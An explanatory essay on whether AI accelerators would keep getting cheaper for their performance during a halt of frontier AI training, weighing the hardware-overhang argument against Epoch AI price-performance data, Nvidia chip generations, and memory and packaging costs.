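# Whether AI chips would keep getting cheaper for their performance if frontier AI training were halted

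## The overhang argument and what it assumes about chips

Frontier AI training produces the most capable AI models. It uses very large numbers of accelerators, which are chips designed mainly for AI arithmetic, such as Nvidia's data-center GPUs and Google's TPUs. Some researchers, and lately some AI companies, want the world to be able to halt this training for a time so that safety research and public institutions can catch up. A common objection is that chips would keep getting better and more plentiful during the halt, and developers could use all the extra computing power at once when it ended. Writers on AI call this extra computing power a hardware overhang or compute overhang.

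The argument runs like this:

1. Developers stop training frontier models.
2. Chip companies carry on. Each generation of chips does more computing per dollar than the one before, and the chips already sold stay in their data centers.
3. The halt ends.
4. Developers can now afford a run many times larger than any before the halt, and they go straight to it.

The danger is that developers would skip intermediate model sizes after a halt, leaving researchers little chance to learn from them before a far stronger model arrives. Developers would skip these sizes only if chips kept improving during the halt, which people tend to take for granted. A post on the blog of the research group AI Impacts states outright that compute "will keep getting cheaper regardless of whether we pause frontier AI".

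OpenAI used a version of the argument in 2023 to defend moving quickly. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that reaching artificial general intelligence sooner would probably slow later progress to stronger systems, "due to less of a compute overhang". That September, the AI researcher Nora Belrose estimated the size of the effect in *AI pause will likely backfire*. She argued that if a pause does not cover hardware research, the price-performance of GPUs (the computing speed that a dollar buys) will keep doubling every 2.5 years, as it did between 2006 and 2021. AI systems would then be 16 times faster after ten years and 256 times faster after twenty, and lifting the pause all at once would make the whole gain available for training.

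Belrose gives the many uses of GPUs outside AI as a reason why governments would find hardware research hard to ban. She doesn't argue that those uses would pay for the research. One point in favor of extending her trend is that most of the years it covers came before the AI boom, so gamers and other buyers must have paid for much of the progress.

### Price, quantity and budget

The argument often merges three quantities. Ignoring idle time, the size of a training run is a simple product:

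computing operations in the run = dollars of chips × operations per second per dollar × seconds of running

The middle term is price-performance, and the dollars are what the developer is willing to spend. The number of chips in existence is not a term in the product, but it limits the total, because a developer cannot rent chips that nobody has made.

OpenAI's sentence shows how easy these are to confuse. In the LessWrong discussion *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, one reader was thinking of budgets that developers could still expand, and found the sentence baffling. If powerful AI arrives soon, the reader argued, developers will still have plenty of room to buy more compute, so the overhang must be large now. Another reader was thinking of cheaper computing, and took Altman to mean that after a ten-year delay the same system might run on a small cluster or even a laptop. *Short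 timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* makes the distinction more clearly, listing advances in computing technology, sudden increases in capital and a moratorium on large runs as separate causes of a jump.

The difference matters most when a halt ends. Developers can use existing chips immediately if the chips' owners free them from other work. Better price-performance helps only as fast as factories can deliver new chips, which can be slow. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) describes chip production as a binding constraint on the AI build-out, since additional manufacturing capacity takes years to build. Budgets could rise or fall during a halt, depending on how much AI is earning.

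### Who buys from whom

Money for better chips passes through a chain of companies. An AI developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI rents much of its computing from hyperscalers, the few companies that own the largest cloud data centers, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Hyperscalers buy accelerators from a chip designer, most often Nvidia, or design their own. Nvidia has no chip factories, so it orders its processors from a foundry, a company that manufactures other firms' designs. For the most advanced chips, the foundry is nearly always TSMC in Taiwan. Each accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory, made by SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data. Joining the processor and memory tightly in one unit is a separate step called advanced packaging, and TSMC does much of that too. Foundries and memory makers buy their machines from equipment makers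 such as ASML, whose lithography systems print the circuit patterns.

Goldman Sachs expects AI capital expenditure on compute, data centers and power to total about $7.6 trillion between 2026 and 2031, as Buntz (2026) reported in *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development*.

Chip designers, foundries, memory makers and equipment makers fund most of their research from sales or from investors hoping for future sales. A halt would reduce demand from AI developers. How much of that loss reaches ASML, an equipment maker, depends on which other buyers step in and how long each company in the supply chain waits before changing its plans.

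### Three kinds of halt

"Halt" can mean quite different things to a chip company.

The mildest kind of halt is a run cap, which bans only training runs above a set size. OpenAI's 2023 essay suggested something similar, that leading developers might at some point agree to limit the growth of compute for new models. A developer under a run cap can use the same chips for smaller runs, experiments or serving customers, so it has little reason to cancel chip orders.

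In a full research halt, companies stop all frontier training and all experiments but keep serving their existing models. They no longer need computing for research and development, so chip orders fall unless inference, the running of trained models for users, grows enough to replace that demand.

In a general AI downturn, spending on running AI falls as well. Nobody proposes this as policy, but a halt could cause such a downturn if investors were funding data centers mainly because they expected better models. A 2025 Fortune commentary on how a fizzling AI boom would affect the chip industry urged chip companies to look for uses outside AI, if only to manage their risk, and to cut the cost of advanced chipmaking to survive a slowdown. That advice makes sense only if the industry depends heavily on AI demand.

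The length of a halt matters as much as its kind. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic has put off pretraining its next model until at least January 2027. In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) quoted the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying the delay will last at least six weeks. At Belrose's rate, chips improve by about 3% in six weeks. A delay that short won't change any chip company's plans or create an overhang worth fearing, but a ten-year halt could do both.

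The proposals of 2026 mostly aim to redirect computing. In July over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help develop the tools to "pace" automated AI development. A report by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, takes pacing to mean that once a research activity passes a risk threshold, companies should get incentives to move compute and talent from it to inference, new applications and safety work. IFP regards a ban on data centers, by contrast, as draconian. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) goes further. Its simplest option is a temporary pause that the government could enforce by making companies spend all their compute on inference, which is almost by definition a full research halt. A looser option reserves 70% of compute for outside users and 25% for safety research whose results companies must publish, leaving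 5% for improving capabilities. All these schemes keep the chips busy, at least on paper, so they depend on customer demand.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) favors having the option of a temporary pause that developers in several countries could verify. Anthropic also expects major changes in the world even if capabilities froze at their present level, which is a reason to think demand for inference would remain strong.

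One prominent proposal would enlarge the overhang on purpose. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026 that its creators offer as a recommendation, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Their deal holds back software from about 2030 while the stock of computing power keeps growing. Tom Davidson objects, in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, that total compute would rise about 100-fold by 2033 and 100-fold again by 2040. The project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an explosion of AI progress five times faster. By that estimate, the explosion would be 25 times faster than otherwise if the deal broke down in 2033, and about 600 times faster if it broke down in 2040. Davidson leans towards stopping hardware growth first and letting software advance slowly. Unlike Belrose's argument, his objection doesn't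 depend on chips improving on their own, because the plan itself calls for the build-up.

### The dispute under RobertM's post

The fullest debate over that assumption took place on LessWrong, under RobertM's post *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, which was written in August 2023 and published later. RobertM mainly argues that a halt would lower demand for nearly everything that advances AI. Companies would invest less in hardware research and new production and make fewer chips, and fewer people would enter the field. Many of these things also have to happen in sequence, so developers might need nearly as long to work through the overhang after a halt as they would have needed without one.

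A commenter, Logan, replied that Nvidia is also a video game graphics company, that demand for inference would keep growing, and that a handful of labs training frontier models cannot account for all demand for hardware. Video games paid for the early GPUs. Logan is right, and these other customers are a reason to think that progress would not stop. But RobertM had claimed only that there would be *less* investment, and their existence doesn't refute that.

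They also disagreed about the chip shortage of 2023. RobertM thought manufacturers were being cautious even during a boom, and expected them to be more cautious still if they lost their largest customers. Logan suggested that there are physical limits on how fast anyone can build, and that Nvidia, as a near-monopolist, was holding back output to raise profits. On the 2026 shortage, CNAS reports that demand has exceeded many chip manufacturers' forecasts, which fits RobertM's explanation, and that new capacity takes years to build, which fits Logan's. In *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt add that a lack of skilled people limits how much manufacturing can grow over a decade, though they still think a significant expansion is plausible.

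Supply limits protect chip production from a small halt. While buyers are queuing for chips, a lost order only shortens the queue, and factories stay full. This protection weakens over time, because which factories exist in four years depends on the sales companies expect when they decide whether to build. All this evidence concerns how many chips the industry can make, not how much better each chip gets.

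Logan also tried to size the overhang from a three-year halt, and got a factor of about 32,000. The figure has three parts.

| Part | Assumed gain in three years | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Three new generations of Nvidia gaming cards, each 4 times better | 64 | Price-performance |
| Better algorithms, at least as fast as hardware | 64 | Software |
| Budgets for the largest run doubling every year | 8 | Willingness to spend |
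| Product | 32,768 | |

The hardware figure is much too high. Nvidia launched the RTX 3090 in September 2020, the 4090 in October 2022 and the 5090 in January 2025, so three years cover about one and a half generations. Even at Logan's fourfold gain per generation, the gain over three years would be a factor of 8. That fourfold gain is also for inference on a single gaming card, while the conclusion is about training per dollar. At Belrose's doubling rate, the three-year gain would be a factor of 2.3.

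Algorithmic progress is separate from chip progress. Logan's evidence for algorithmic progress is that hobbyists keep finding ways to run models faster on their own machines, which makes models cheaper to use but not obviously cheaper to train. RobertM asked whether labs would really keep raising their budgets along a smooth exponential through a pause, and what would happen if the pause lasted ten years.

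If the chip factor is 2.3 instead of 64 and the other factors are unchanged, the product is still about 1,200, or about ten doublings. An opponent of halts may well find that alarming enough. But chips then account for little more than one of those doublings, so the argument depends mainly on software and money.

Other commenters thought the answer depended on the type and length of the halt. One estimated that capping only the largest training runs would leave 90% of the overhang problem, since research would continue and existing models already earn money. The same commenter thought that limited supply chains and expertise hold back hardware more than demand does, though they granted that demand has some effect. Another pointed out that existing commitments would delay any cut in hardware research for a few years.

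None of them said how much demand might matter, and the size of the overhang depends heavily on it. Suppose a halt meant that chips' performance per dollar doubled every five years instead of every 2.5. Logan would be right that progress continued and RobertM that it had slowed, but performance per dollar would grow by a factor of 4 over ten years instead of 16.

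## How price-performance is measured and how fast it has risen

Belrose's doubling time of 2.5 years matches studies of GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, finds a faster rate for more recent years: the price-performance of AI chips grew by about 49% a year from early 2023 to the end of 2025, doubling every 1.7 years. Over ten years, that would mean a 54-fold gain instead of Belrose's 16-fold. The two rates come from different chips, years and kinds of arithmetic.

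### Epoch AI's formula

For each quarter, Epoch AI divides the performance of all the AI chips sold by the money buyers spent on them:

price-performance = total performance of the chips sold ÷ total spending on those chips

Performance means the peak speed on the manufacturer's specification sheet, and spending is in constant 2025 dollars. Chips that sell in larger numbers count for more. The data cover 24 chips, and Nvidia's account for most of the spending.

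An AI chip's speed depends on how many bits it uses to store each number (32, 16, 8 or 4), and halving the bits roughly doubles the operations per second. To put different formats on one scale, Epoch AI multiplies operations per second by the number of bits, which gives bit-operations per second. Nvidia's H100, for example, can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second or 1,980 trillion 8-bit ones, and both come to about 15,800 trillion bit-operations per second. At the H100's 2025 price of $26,000, that is about 610 billion bit-operations per second per dollar.

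The average price-performance of all chips sold rose from about 560 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to 1.4 trillion in the last quarter of 2025. The 49% annual growth rate comes from an exponential curve fitted to the twelve quarters. Its 90% confidence interval is 36% to 66%, which means doubling every 2.3 to 1.4 years. Without the inflation adjustment, the rate is 45%.

Measuring performance in bit-operations can favor some number formats over others. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, note that Nvidia's B300 does 4-bit arithmetic about 3.1 times as fast as 8-bit, rather than the expected two times, so its bit-operations score is more than 50% higher in 4-bit. Epoch AI's figures for the GB300, which pairs the same kind of GPU with an Nvidia processor, are consistent with the 4-bit speed. But Epoch AI's *AI Chip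 Sales*, a database of how many chips each company sells, compares chips at 8 bits because major labs now widely train in 8-bit formats. Scoring the GB300 at 8 bits would lower the fitted growth rate from 49% to about 40%.

### One jump in three years

Price-performance grew unevenly, not at a steady 49% a year. It rose by only about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell generation (including the GB200 and GB300) replaced its Hopper generation (the H100 and H200). Hopper's share of spending fell from 71% in the third quarter of 2024 to 1% by the end of 2025, when the GB200 and GB300 accounted for 79%.

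In Epoch AI's data, each chip's price-performance hardly changes after launch, so nearly all the growth came from this switch. Once most buyers had switched, growth almost stopped again, with the average rising by less than 3% between the third and fourth quarters of 2025.

These steps make the effect of a short halt hard to judge. If a one-year halt had begun in the first quarter of 2023, price-performance would have risen only 3% during it, and people might have concluded that the halt had stopped chip progress. If it had begun in the third quarter of 2024, price-performance would have more than doubled, and the halt would have seemed to make no difference. The halt would have had little to do with either result, because companies had designed nearly all the chips on sale before it began. A fairer test would compare one generation with the next. Nvidia's last three generations of top data-center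 GPUs came out in 2020, 2022 and 2024, so that test would take at least two years, and longer if the halt must have time to affect a chip's design.

The confidence interval doesn't account for this problem, because the twelve quarters include only one change of chip generation, and no statistical analysis of them can show how large the next change will be. The result also depends on how one fits the trend line. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives growth of about 40% a year.

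The average can also change when chips haven't improved. In early 2025, more than 10% of spending went to the H20, a chip Nvidia sold in China under US export rules. It offered about a third of the H100's performance per dollar. Sales of the H20 then collapsed, and its disappearance alone would have raised the average by about 9%.

Google's TPUs could have a larger effect. The TPU v6e offers 2.5 times the performance per dollar of the GB300, partly because Epoch AI prices TPUs near what Google pays to have them made, while Nvidia's prices include Nvidia's profit. Moving a tenth of all spending at the end of 2025 from the GB300 to the v6e would have raised average performance per dollar by 15%. Buyers may be making such a shift now. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the TPUs shipped by Broadcom, Google's main partner in making them, doubled between the second and third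 quarters of 2026.

### Why the older series are slower

The older studies compare chips by release date, without weighting them by sales, and measure speed only in 32-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* covers 470 GPUs from AMD, Intel and Nvidia. Price-performance doubled every 2.46 years for the whole set, every 2.07 years for the 26 GPUs that researchers had used for notable machine-learning models, and every 2.95 years for the GPUs that offered the best value in each month. Epoch AI preferred the figure of about 2.5 years because labs might have been spending more to get better GPUs, making the machine-learning trend look too fast. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) later put the doubling time at 2.1 years for AI chips and kept 2.5 years for GPUs in general.

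These rates are slower mainly because they count only ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which is a poor measure of an AI chip because it leaves out the speedups from tensor cores and lower-precision arithmetic. Tensor cores are units built for the matrix multiplication that AI relies on. The 2023 study found that chips with tensor cores ran 16-bit arithmetic about 8 times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and 8-bit about 13 times as fast. On the H100, 16-bit was 15 times as fast and 8-bit was 30 times as fast.

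Chip designers have also given 32-bit speed less priority. By Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, released in August 2025, is only about 20% faster than the H200 in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, but its price is well over 20% higher, so it offers less 32-bit performance per dollar. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* still charts 32-bit speed, with a note that modern training usually runs in faster formats.

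Del Sozzo and colleagues tracked Nvidia's data-center GPUs from 2007 to 2025, including tensor-core performance for each format from when tensor cores first supported it. Performance per dollar grew by 40.8% a year in 16-bit arithmetic and 31.3% in 32-bit. Both rates cover the same GPUs and years, so the choice of format alone accounts for the difference of almost ten percentage points. The researchers did not adjust prices for inflation, and doing so would add about three percentage points to each rate.

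A third estimate, also from Epoch AI, is 30% a year (Rahman 2024, *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year*). Epoch AI divided the price of a whole eight-GPU Nvidia server by eight, so the price per GPU includes a share of the cost of the server and its internal connections. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, gives a close figure of 32% a year, or a doubling time of about 2.5 years across chip generations since the early 2010s, and finds that Blackwell continues the pattern.

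### What the purchase price and the specification sheet leave out

Counting the costs of electricity and buildings would make computing more expensive at every date, but probably wouldn't change the price-performance trend much. An AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, and a data center as a whole draws roughly twice as much as its chips. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that comes to about $1,400 a year per chip, which is small next to a purchase price in the tens of thousands of dollars. According to Epoch AI, energy efficiency has improved about as fast as price-performance, so a dollar's worth of chips has needed roughly the same number of watts throughout, and companies size cooling and power equipment by the watt as well.

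A chip reaches its peak speed only if memory and networking can supply data fast enough. AI training typically runs at 20% to 70% of that peak. Memory has improved far more slowly than arithmetic. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory capacity per dollar grew by 9.0% a year and memory bandwidth, the speed at which data reach the processor, by 7.8%. Workloads limited mainly by memory would gain much less than 49% a year.

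Some inference has gained much more, however. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) compared Blackwell, Hopper and AMD chips on real inference. By their specifications, Blackwell chips do about twice as much computing per dollar as an H100. According to SemiWiki's summary of the benchmark, racks of 72 linked Blackwell GPUs produced 9.7 to 65 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) per dollar as Hopper, depending on how quickly each user needed a response. Fast links between the GPUs let operators spread a large model over the whole rack.

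Epoch AI has since built an index of inference performance that includes memory and the links between chips. By that index, the world's capacity for agentic inference, in which models carry out long tasks, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Bit-operations are a reasonable first measure for the overhang argument, which is about training, but they could badly understate how much cheaper it becomes to run the resulting models.

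Rents for existing chips rose in 2026. A one-year H100 rental went from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to The Technology Express' *Nvidia H100 Prices Surge as AI Demand Outpaces Supply*. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes the rise to a surge in demand for AI models and to AI companies raising money to buy computing. In September, an H100 cost $3.28 an hour to rent and a B200, a Blackwell chip, cost $6.75, according to 정 (2026) in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. The B200 is about 2.3 times as fast by its specifications and cost about 2.1 times as much, so renting the newer chip gave only about 10% more computing per dollar. By comparison, buying a GB200 instead of an H100 at the end of 2025 gave 76% more computing per dollar.

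Rental prices matter a great deal to anyone planning a training run, but they are a poor measure of technical progress because they depend on how scarce chips are as well as how good they are. The data are also messy. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) found that in mid-October actual deals averaged $2.74 on one index, while the median advertised price was $3.53. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* found that the median posted price for the newest group of GPUs rose from $2.12 to $5.45 an hour between October 2024 and November 2026, but the mix of GPUs on offer changed over that time.

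Epoch AI uses a single price for each chip the whole time it is on sale, except for the H100, whose price in the data falls from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. If Nvidia responded to a halt by discounting chips already on the market, the discount might not appear in the data at all.

### Choosing a baseline

The choice of series matters more the longer a halt lasts. The table shows the gain if each trend simply continued.

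| Series | Growth per year | Gain in 3 years | Gain in 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI: AI chips sold 2023–2025, bit-operations | 49% | 3.3× | 54× |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues: Nvidia data-center GPUs 2007–2025, 16-bit, not adjusted for inflation | 41% | 2.8× | 31× |
| Epoch AI: all GPUs 2006–2021, 32-bit | 33% | 2.3× | 17× |
| Epoch AI: leading AI chips, including server costs | 30% | 2.2× | 14× |
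| Del Sozzo and colleagues: memory bandwidth, not adjusted for inflation | 8% | 1.3× | 2.1× |

Epoch AI finds that the GB300 offers about 37 times the price-performance of Nvidia's P100 from 2016. Over nine years, that is also a rise of about 49% a year, which suggests that the 49% figure doesn't just reflect a single good generation.

But the P100 had no tensor cores, and Nvidia can introduce those only once. Number formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to shrink them further. So 30% a year is the safer baseline for how fast price-performance would rise over several years without a halt, and 49% is a reasonable high case. Whether 30% is too cautious depends on how much of the past gain came from one-time changes.

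## Where the gains in AI chips come from

The peak inference speed of Nvidia's top data-center GPU rose about a thousandfold between 2012 and 2022, from 4 trillion operations per second to 4,000 trillion. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, divided the gain into four factors in *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023). He gave a newer breakdown, covering a 5,000-fold gain through the Blackwell generation, in a lecture, *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026).

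| Source of gain | 2012–2022 | 2012–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller number formats | 16× | 32× |
| Instructions that each do more work | 12.5× | about 13× |
| Smaller transistors | 2.5× | 3× |
| Skipping zeros (sparsity) | 2× | 2× |
| Two dies sold as one GPU | – | 2× |
| Total | 1,000× | 5,000× |

Dally gave no figure for instructions in the newer lecture, and 13 is what remains after dividing the total by the other factors.

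Both totals are for peak speed per chip, so they overstate the gain in price-performance. Going from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers accounts for a factor of 4, which Epoch AI's bit-operations measure cancels out. The factor for sparsity is mostly theoretical, because AI developers hardly used the feature. Without these two factors, the thousandfold gain is about 125-fold. Chips also became more expensive. Epoch AI finds that, in 2025 dollars, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016.

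### Smaller transistors

Shrinking transistors lets a foundry fit more of them in the same area of silicon, and each one uses less energy when it switches. For decades, smaller transistors also ran faster without producing more heat per square millimeter, a pattern called Dennard scaling. That ended in the mid-2000s, and heat now limits how many transistors can work at once. According to *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025), each new process node brings a smaller improvement than the one before.

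Dally measures the contribution of smaller transistors by performance per watt. He found a threefold improvement over the 12 years, as Nvidia went from a 28 nm process to a 4 nm one. The sevenfold drop in those numbers overstates the improvement because the names of process nodes are partly marketing. The spacing between a chip's wires, which Dally thinks matters most, shrank slightly less than threefold.

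Transistor density rose by a factor of 7.6 between Nvidia's 2012 design, which Wccftech lists at 7.1 billion transistors on 551 mm², and the H100, which it lists at 80 billion on 814 mm². Dally credits smaller transistors with only a factor of 2.5 over the same decade.

Performance per watt shows roughly how much the 2012 design would have gained from a newer process. Transistor density shows how much room designers had for new circuits, and the matrix units behind the 12.5-fold gain needed a lot of room. On the 28 nm process, a chip the size of the H100 would have held about 10 billion transistors. So some of the gain that Dally credits to better instructions and number formats also required smaller transistors.

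### Smaller numbers and larger instructions

Halving the number of bits in each number cuts the work of multiplying two numbers to a quarter, because, as in long multiplication, every digit of one multiplies every digit of the other. According to Dally's slides, an 8-bit integer multiplication uses 0.2 picojoules and a 32-bit one uses 3.1. The 8-bit circuit is also 12 times smaller. The bit-operations measure adjusts for only a factor of 4 of these savings, so Epoch AI's growth rate still includes part of the benefit of smaller formats and should fall when designers run out of them.

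Keeping 4-bit numbers accurate is difficult because each can take only 16 values. Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, gives each group of 16 numbers a shared scale factor, which fits the available values to that group's range. The scale factor takes up 8 bits, so each number uses 4.5 bits on average. Another technique is to cut off the few extreme values in a network and use the available values for the range where most of the numbers lie. Dally reports that choosing the cutoff well makes 4 bits nearly as accurate as 6.

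The gain from instructions comes from reducing overhead. Before a GPU can do any arithmetic, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and collect the numbers. In the older manufacturing process that Dally uses for comparison, this takes about 30 picojoules, while multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third takes 1.5. The overhead was 20 times the energy used for the arithmetic. In 2017 Nvidia introduced tensor cores, which multiply two small matrices with a single instruction. One such instruction does 128 operations and uses 110 picojoules for them, while the overhead is still 30 picojoules.

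Overhead is now about 11% of the energy spent on arithmetic. Nvidia has almost used up this source of gain, because removing the rest of the overhead would cut the total by only a tenth.

### Sparsity and extra dies

Many of the weights in a neural network are close to zero, and a chip can save work by skipping them. Hardware handles irregularly placed zeros poorly, so since 2020 Nvidia's chips have used a fixed pattern in which two of every four weights are zero. This doubles the speed on the specification sheet. But developers had to prune and then retrain their models to use the pattern, and Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) write in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* that nobody did so.

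Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation, applies the same pattern to activations, the intermediate results a model computes as it runs. This avoids retraining the model, but Nvidia has published no data on how much it reduces accuracy.

Adding dies is the least impressive source of gain. A lithography machine can print a die no larger than about 800 mm², and Nvidia's chips reached that size years ago. With Blackwell, Nvidia joined two such dies and sold them as one GPU, which Dally admits was a bit of a cheat. The fast link between them is useful, but the manufacturer has to pay for both dies, so doubling the silicon does little for performance per dollar.

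There may also be practical limits to adding more dies to a package. Nvidia's roadmap (2025) included a package with four full-sized dies, but HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* reports that the company canceled a four-die version of Rubin because of technical problems.

### Memory, packaging and links

Dally's breakdown covers only arithmetic, not memory. When a language model writes text, the chip must read the model's weights from memory again for each new token. Serving many users at once lets the chip use each read for all of them, but during inference it still often has to wait for data from memory. The speed of training and of processing a prompt depends more on arithmetic, since the chip can use each weight for many tokens at a time.

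High-bandwidth memory (HBM) stacks memory dies to provide more bandwidth. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) lists six generations, over which the bandwidth of one stack rose from 128 to 2,048 gigabytes per second. But HBM's cost per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth each rose by 35% between 2023 and 2025, because taller stacks and denser dies are harder to make. The cost of ordinary memory roughly halved on both measures between 2022 and 2025.

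A normal circuit board can't carry enough wires between HBM and a processor, so the two sit on a shared base with much finer wiring. Making that base and attaching everything to it is called advanced packaging. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) finds that shortages of packaging capacity and HBM have repeatedly limited how many accelerators companies could make.

The links that let one large model run across many GPUs have improved too. Nvidia doubled their speed from 900 to 1,800 gigabytes per second with Blackwell and doubled it again with Rubin.

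### From the A100 to Rubin

Nvidia's specifications show some of these factors separately over four generations of chips. The A100, from 2020, did 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second without sparsity. Nvidia lists Rubin, which it is now shipping, at 35,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, 112 times as many.

| Step | Smaller number format | Second die | More speed per die | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
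| A100 (16-bit) to H100 (8-bit) | 2× | – | 3.2× | 6.4× |
| H100 (8-bit) to Blackwell (4-bit) | 2× | 2× | 1.25× | 5× |
| Blackwell to Rubin (both 4-bit) | – | – | 3.5× | 3.5× |
| A100 to Rubin | 4× | 2× | 14× | 112× |

Nvidia (2022) attributed the H100's performance gain per die over the A100 to three changes. The H100 had 22% more processing units, each unit did twice as much per clock cycle in the same number format, and the clock ran about 30% faster. TSMC's newer process, nominally two node generations after the A100's, made room for the extra units and allowed the faster clock.

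Nvidia built Blackwell on a slightly improved version of the H100's process rather than a new node. Blackwell has 208 billion transistors on two dies, or 30% more per die than the H100. Speed per die in 8-bit arithmetic rose by only 25% in two years. The rest of Blackwell's fivefold speed gain over the H100 came from using 4-bit numbers and adding the second die. This helps explain why a GB200 offered only 76% more bit-operations per dollar than an H100.

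For Rubin, Nvidia moved to a 3 nm process and fitted about 60% more transistors on each die. Nvidia reports 224 processing units, 40% more than Blackwell's full design, and tensor cores that do twice as much work per clock cycle. Together, those two changes increase performance by a factor of 2.8. The remaining factor of 1.25, which brings the total gain to 3.5, probably comes mostly from a faster clock.

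Nvidia increasingly designed these chips for low-precision arithmetic. In 16-bit arithmetic, Rubin is only 13 times as fast as the A100, or 6.4 times per die. Rubin is 4.4 times as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, while the H100 was only twice as fast. A developer who needed 16-bit arithmetic would have seen much less progress than the headline figures show.

Rubin also costs more to own and run. Ibarra and colleagues estimate the cost at $3.57 an hour per GPU, including electricity and the data center, compared with $1.84 for a GB200. Since Rubin is 3.5 times as fast, it provides 1.8 times as much computing per dollar. The two chips came out about two years apart, so this is a gain of roughly 34% a year, close to the 30% baseline.

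Early inference tests fit that figure fairly well. Ibarra and colleagues calculate that Rubin, running on a preproduction rack at the cloud company CoreWeave, produced about 1.5 times as many tokens per dollar as a GB200 at ordinary speeds, and 3 times as many for users who wanted very fast responses.

### Why cheaper transistors would save little

Most of the money that companies spend on parts for AI chips goes to memory. Epoch AI estimated the spending of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon on four kinds of parts:

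| Part | First quarter of 2024 | Fourth quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory (HBM) | 52% | 63% |
| Logic dies | 14% | 13% |
| Advanced packaging | 19% | 15% |
| Other parts | 15% | 10% |

Total spending on these parts rose from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. The estimates are uncertain, but HBM is the largest cost across Epoch AI's range. Even with the cost of HBM at the bottom of that range and all the other costs at the top, HBM would have made up 54% of spending at the end of 2025.

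Epoch AI's *NVIDIA's B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* breaks down the production cost of a single Blackwell GPU. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) costs $2,900 and packaging costs $1,100. About $1,000 more covers good dies and memory that the manufacturer throws away when packaging fails. The two logic dies, which do all the computing, cost $900.

If the cost of making those two dies fell by half and nothing else changed, the manufacturer would save $450, plus about $120 on the dies it throws away. The B200 would then cost about 9% less to make. Buyers pay $30,000 to $40,000, so even if Nvidia passed on the whole saving, the price would fall by less than 2%. Most of the price is Nvidia's margin, which can change without any change in technology.

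A designer could instead keep the dies at $900 and put twice as many transistors on them. If the chip then did twice as much arithmetic with the same memory, its manufacturing cost per operation would halve. But if the designer had to double the memory, packaging and everything else to make full use of the new transistors, the cost per operation would fall by only 7%.

Nvidia's choices are closer to the case with the small saving. From the H100 to Blackwell, 8-bit speed rose 2.5-fold and memory bandwidth 2.4-fold. From Blackwell to Rubin, speed rose 3.5-fold and bandwidth between 2.4-fold and 2.8-fold, depending on which of Nvidia's figures one uses. Blackwell Ultra also has 96 gigabytes more memory than the B200, which costs $1,440 at Epoch AI's price of $15 a gigabyte, more than the two logic dies combined.

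A new process node improves price-performance mainly by letting designers add more computing power for each dollar spent on memory. Training can make better use of that extra computing power than inference can, so better transistors help the training runs central to the overhang argument more than one would expect from memory's share of costs.

### How much room is left

Number formats can't keep shrinking as they have. Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings, and only two more would reach a single bit. In an earlier talk covered by The Next Platform, Dally did not expect inference to go much below 4 bits, because accuracy starts to suffer. By 2026 he was more optimistic, saying that chips could use "quite a bit less than four bits", though he also said the easy gains were gone.

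Rubin can already store each weight as a 3-bit code that points to one of eight values in a small table. The chip then looks up the value and multiplies in 8-bit arithmetic, so the shorter code saves memory but doesn't reduce the computation needed for the multiplication.

Training has a little more to gain from lower precision, since Nvidia lists a 4-bit training speed for Rubin that is twice its 8-bit speed. Labs that train in 8 bits could double their speed on chips already on sale if they learned to train well in 4. They could make that change during a halt or right after it. Chips could also store numbers as logarithms, which turns multiplication into addition, but Dally says such formats haven't caught on because ordinary ones are almost as good.

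Progress without new formats has still been fast. *AI and ML Accelerator Survey and Trends* (2022) found that peak speed within any one format rose at most about 30-fold in ten years, or about 40% a year. These figures are per chip and don't account for any increase in price.

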